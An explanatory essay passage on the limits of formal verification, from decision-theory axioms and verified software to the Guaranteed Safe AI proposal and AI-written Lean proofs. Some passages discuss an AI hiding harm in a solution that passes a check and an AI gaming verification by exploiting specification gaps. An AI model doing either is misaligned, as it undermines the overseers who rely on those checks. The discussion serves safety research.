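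Independence requires separate tests that use lotteries. Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes has a utility function, so finding one doesn't show how a model treats risk. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 4 and 10 on a scale fitted to other lotteries. A model that maximizes expected utility should prefer a lottery with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes, which has an expected utility of 5, to the middle outcome for certain. *Utility Engineering* therefore considers separately whether a model's utility function has the expected-utility property.

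Even a model that passed every such test might not work by maximizing utility. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) observe that we can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller even though it isn't one. Similarly, a utility function fitted to some of a model's answers may predict its other answers well without describing any goal inside the model.

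If a theorem depends only on choices, it may be enough for its axioms to predict those choices, provided that the axioms also hold in the situations where someone wants to apply the theorem. The data are much less direct evidence about whether an agent ought to satisfy the axioms. A person who rejects independence after hearing the case for it provides at least some evidence about what thoughtful people can accept. A model's endorsement of the axiom is weaker evidence, because the model may be repeating textbooks from its training data. Models' behaviour is more relevant to the shutdown theorems, but those theorems concern agents that can actually influence whether someone switches them off, and Cullen and colleagues tested models only on imaginary choices.

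## What happened when formally verified systems were used

Experiments on people and language models test a theorem's conditions in situations that an experimenter designs. Engineering provides another kind of evidence. For about twenty years, engineers have built compilers, operating-system kernels and databases with mathematical proofs of correctness, and other people have used these systems and looked for faults in them.

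### What a proof about software takes for granted

Formal verification means proving that a program or a chip satisfies a specification, which is an exact statement of what it should do. The specification for a program that sorts lists might require the output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A specification also includes assumptions about the program's surroundings, for example that the network delivers every message exactly once.

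In a machine-checked proof, a computer verifies every step. The result still depends on parts that nobody has proved correct, which engineers call the trusted computing base. These usually include the specification, the checking software, the operating system and the hardware. If a verified system fails, either the proof contains an error or one of its assumptions is false.

### Three verified distributed systems

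*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and uses a protocol to keep the copies consistent. Programmers often make mistakes when they implement such protocols, but Fonseca and colleagues looked for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none. They did find 16 bugs elsewhere.

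| Where the bugs were | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Nine made servers crash or hang |
| Specifications | 2 | Incorrect programs could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could report incorrect programs as verified, and one stopped the prover from running |
| Implementations of the protocols | 0 | None |

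Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. Suppose Ana sets her status to "away" and then to "back", and Ben replies "welcome back". If the network repeats Ana's first message, a server may apply it again, and a third person would then see Ben's reply next to the status "away". The proof is still correct, because it ruled this out only for a reliable network.

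One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable the code that discards repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. A shop that relied on the changed version might charge a customer twice for one order. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because they interpreted the promised property differently.

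The most alarming bug was in a script that read the verifier's output. The script stopped reading after the first message, so it missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. It therefore passed any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. However, Fonseca and colleagues found no serious bugs in the core of any verifier, the part that checks the reasoning.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total numbers of bugs, since the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the right comparison is with systems checked by other techniques, given the same resources. The study can't be used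 to make that comparison, but Fonseca and colleagues explain why verification helps. A verified component can fail only if a programmer makes a mistake and a flaw in the specification or verifier happens to hide it, whereas in unverified code the programmer's mistake is enough.

### A compiler and an operating-system kernel

A study of compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, came closer to the comparison Jones wanted because it ran the same kind of test on verified and unverified software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested translated some valid program incorrectly.

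CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. In one test, a program compared −1 with a number that is always 0 or 1, and the translated version wrongly treated −1 as larger. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, which processes the program before the verified part does. Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of a processor. The processor stores a certain number in 16 bits, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767, but the model omitted this limit and CompCert produced −44,432. CompCert's developers had assumed that the tool that processes its output would catch such errors, and it did.

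Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimizations, which rewrite a program to make it run faster. Of the 79 bugs they reported in GCC, a widely used compiler without a proof, 49 were in its optimizations. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. They tested the version under development in early 2011 for the equivalent of about six years on a single processor and found no incorrect translations, which was true of no other compiler they tested. Their randomly generated test programs did not use some common features, such as text strings and numbers with decimal fractions, so the result doesn't cover those.

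The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, publish a list of what their proofs take for granted. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to memory and hardware. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these assumptions:

- About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors, and similar amounts for others, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel are correct.
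- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which information could leak.

The developers know the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. One program might learn about another's secrets from how long an operation takes. The proof remains valid, but it shows only that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, because these are "much more likely to cause problems". The bugs in the distributed systems and in CompCert support that advice.

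Verification also rules out whole classes of common errors in the seL4 kernel, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. The kernel's developers add that users may still expect behaviour that the proofs do not cover.

### Security proofs for Wi-Fi and cryptography

In 2017 the security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on the handshake that Wi-Fi devices use to agree on an encryption key. Changhua He and colleagues had proved in 2005 that the handshake keeps this key secret, among other security properties. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack does not contradict the proven properties. The attacker makes a device reinstall a key it is already using, without learning the key. This resets a counter that must never repeat a value under the same key, which weakens the encryption. The proof did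 not model when a device installs a key. Manufacturers could fix the flaw with software updates, without replacing the protocol.

Errors also occur in the proofs themselves. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a method of preparing messages for encryption, with a security proof. Cryptographers believed the proof covered attackers who can have other messages of their choice decrypted, but in 2001 Victor Shoup found that it did not. Other cryptographers soon proved that the method was secure against such attackers when used with RSA, the encryption system most people used it with, and in 2011 Gilles Barthe and colleagues published a machine-checked proof.

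The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes used this case in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which began a long dispute in 2004. Most security proofs in cryptography show that anyone who could break a system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard, such as factoring very large numbers. Koblitz and Menezes argued that such proofs often give less assurance than their name suggests. Besides errors, they pointed to definitions of security that may not match real attacks and guarantees too weak to matter at the key sizes people use.

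A proof can be correct, and its assumption true, yet guarantee too little security. Suppose that solving the mathematical problem takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and that the proof turns any attack that takes *t* steps into a solution that takes 2⁶⁰ × *t* steps. It follows only that an attack takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, which an ordinary computer can manage. Someone who reads only that the system is "provably secure" will expect far more security than that.

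The cryptographer Oded Goldreich replied in 2006 that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood theoretical research in cryptography. Defenders of provable security also argue that testing can't rule out attacks nobody has thought of, and that people can criticize and improve a definition only once someone has stated it exactly. These are good reasons to keep proving theorems, and computers can now catch errors like the one Shoup found, but they can't verify that a definition of security covers the attacks people will face.

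### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to apply verification to AI. They argue that testing can find dangerous behaviour but can't show that there is none. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful systems to provide a quantitative guarantee instead, using three components:

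- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI, or a particular output of the AI, meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI that controls a power grid, the specification might limit the probability of a blackout, and the world model would describe how the grid responds to each command. Nobody would need to understand how the AI works internally. The guarantee could also be weaker than a full proof. For example, it could be an upper limit on the probability of harm, like the bounds Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, has helped prove for a Bayesian predictor.

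Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out what could go wrong.

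Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take the model's errors into account. Suppose the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. If an AI is proved safe in the model for 1,000 steps, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Over 100,000 steps the guaranteed probability falls almost to zero, so developers would have to renew the guarantee often. They would also need a reliable estimate of the error rate, which can't come from the theorem.

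*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Where probabilities are unknown, it can allow a set of them, as infra-Bayesian agents do. If the model allows everything that could happen, anything proved safe in the model is safe in reality. A monitor could also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler backup system if they differ.

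A model in which the network could lose and repeat messages would have exposed Chapar's bugs before anyone ran the system, but the developers had to know to include those possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues are right that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This helps with assumptions that someone has written down, like those on seL4's list, but the Wi-Fi proof failed to protect users because it left out a step that turned out to matter.

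They also argue that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires a predictable world. If so, it should be possible to build an accurate model of that world. However, an AI might predict the world well without giving people a model they can check. It also needs an accurate model of only the plan it is carrying out, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every plan it might choose.

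### Specifying harm

The safety specification is also difficult to write, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose we want a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

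*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that developers can specify which states a particular system must not enter instead of defining harm in general. For a power grid, engineers already know much of what such a specification should contain. Developers also may not need to prove that a powerful controller is always safe, because it can be enough to show, a few steps ahead, that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety.

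Another worry is that an AI could hide something harmful in a solution that passes the check. The proposed defence is to require a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. Since many tasks have more than one good solution, a further proposal is to limit the AI's freedom to choose among them.

The defence concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. It recommends the approach for areas such as power grids and supply chains, where scientists understand the system well. Many people now use AI by talking to it, so the approach leaves out much of what AI currently does. Narrow guarantees could still reduce the damage a hostile person or AI could cause, for example by removing flaws from the software that runs a water supply.

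### The British programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this proposal since 2024, at first under Dalrymple. The original aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced a change of plan. ARIA had intended to pay a team to develop specialized AI for the project, but Dalrymple now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He cited HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, as proof that verified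 software can be meaningfully secure.

By May 2026, Ammann judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme had moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software and other verified designs. It will apply these tools first to cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. The new plan starts with software, where verification has its best record, but still includes work on models of physical systems.

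### Proofs written by AI systems

Until recently, verifying software took so much skilled labour that few projects attempted it. AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. One example concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. Since 1965 the usual method has needed about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that, in the standard theoretical model, the minimum is about *N* times the square root of log *N*.

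Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes how a blogger known as Ikesan rebuilt OpenAI's Lean proof within a day. The rebuild took about four hours and found no gaps or added axioms. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, Lean rejected it. Readers can know that the conclusion follows without understanding the argument or trusting the AI that produced it. OpenAI has published other AI-written results without such a check, and according to a note quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), some of these "could have issues".

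Lean does not check whether the model describes real computers. In this model, called a linear circuit, each operation forms a weighted sum of two numbers that are already available. The model counts only these operations, not moving data or reading memory, which take up most of the running time of real Fourier transforms. The weights may also be so large that rounding errors would ruin the result. Even if we count only operations, the new method could make the transform of a million samples at most four or five times faster, because log *N* is then roughly 20, and 20 divided by its square root is about 4.5. Maier therefore expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the old method. The proof that no method can do better also applies only to linear circuits, which, unlike real computers, can't manipulate the individual digits of a number.

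Another proof can sometimes close part of the gap between a formal statement and its intended use. In the same release, OpenAI proved in Lean that a certain kind of mathematical network needs many parts to test whether all the items in a list are different, but the proof did not cover Boolean circuits, the usual model of digital hardware. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplies a Lean proof that connects these networks to Boolean circuits. However many such proofs people add, connecting a mathematical model to a physical machine still requires measurement.

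The easier it is to prove software correct, the more its specification matters. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Dalrymple points out that an AI trained to write verified code will find it harder to cheat, because a proof must cover every case, not just the tested ones. But the proof covers only the specified property, so the AI can still exploit anything the specification leaves out. When Fonseca and colleagues made random changes to three of IronFleet's functions, they needed an average of between 18 and about 8,000 attempts, depending on the function, to disable the removal of repeated requests and still pass verification. An AI rewarded for passing verification could make far more attempts.

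The same kind of search can also improve a specification. Fonseca and colleagues recommend putting bugs into a program to see whether verification catches them. AI systems could do this on a large scale and show people the programs that pass verification but behave strangely. Someone would then have to decide, as IronFleet's developers did, whether the behaviour is a fault or something the specification was never meant to exclude.
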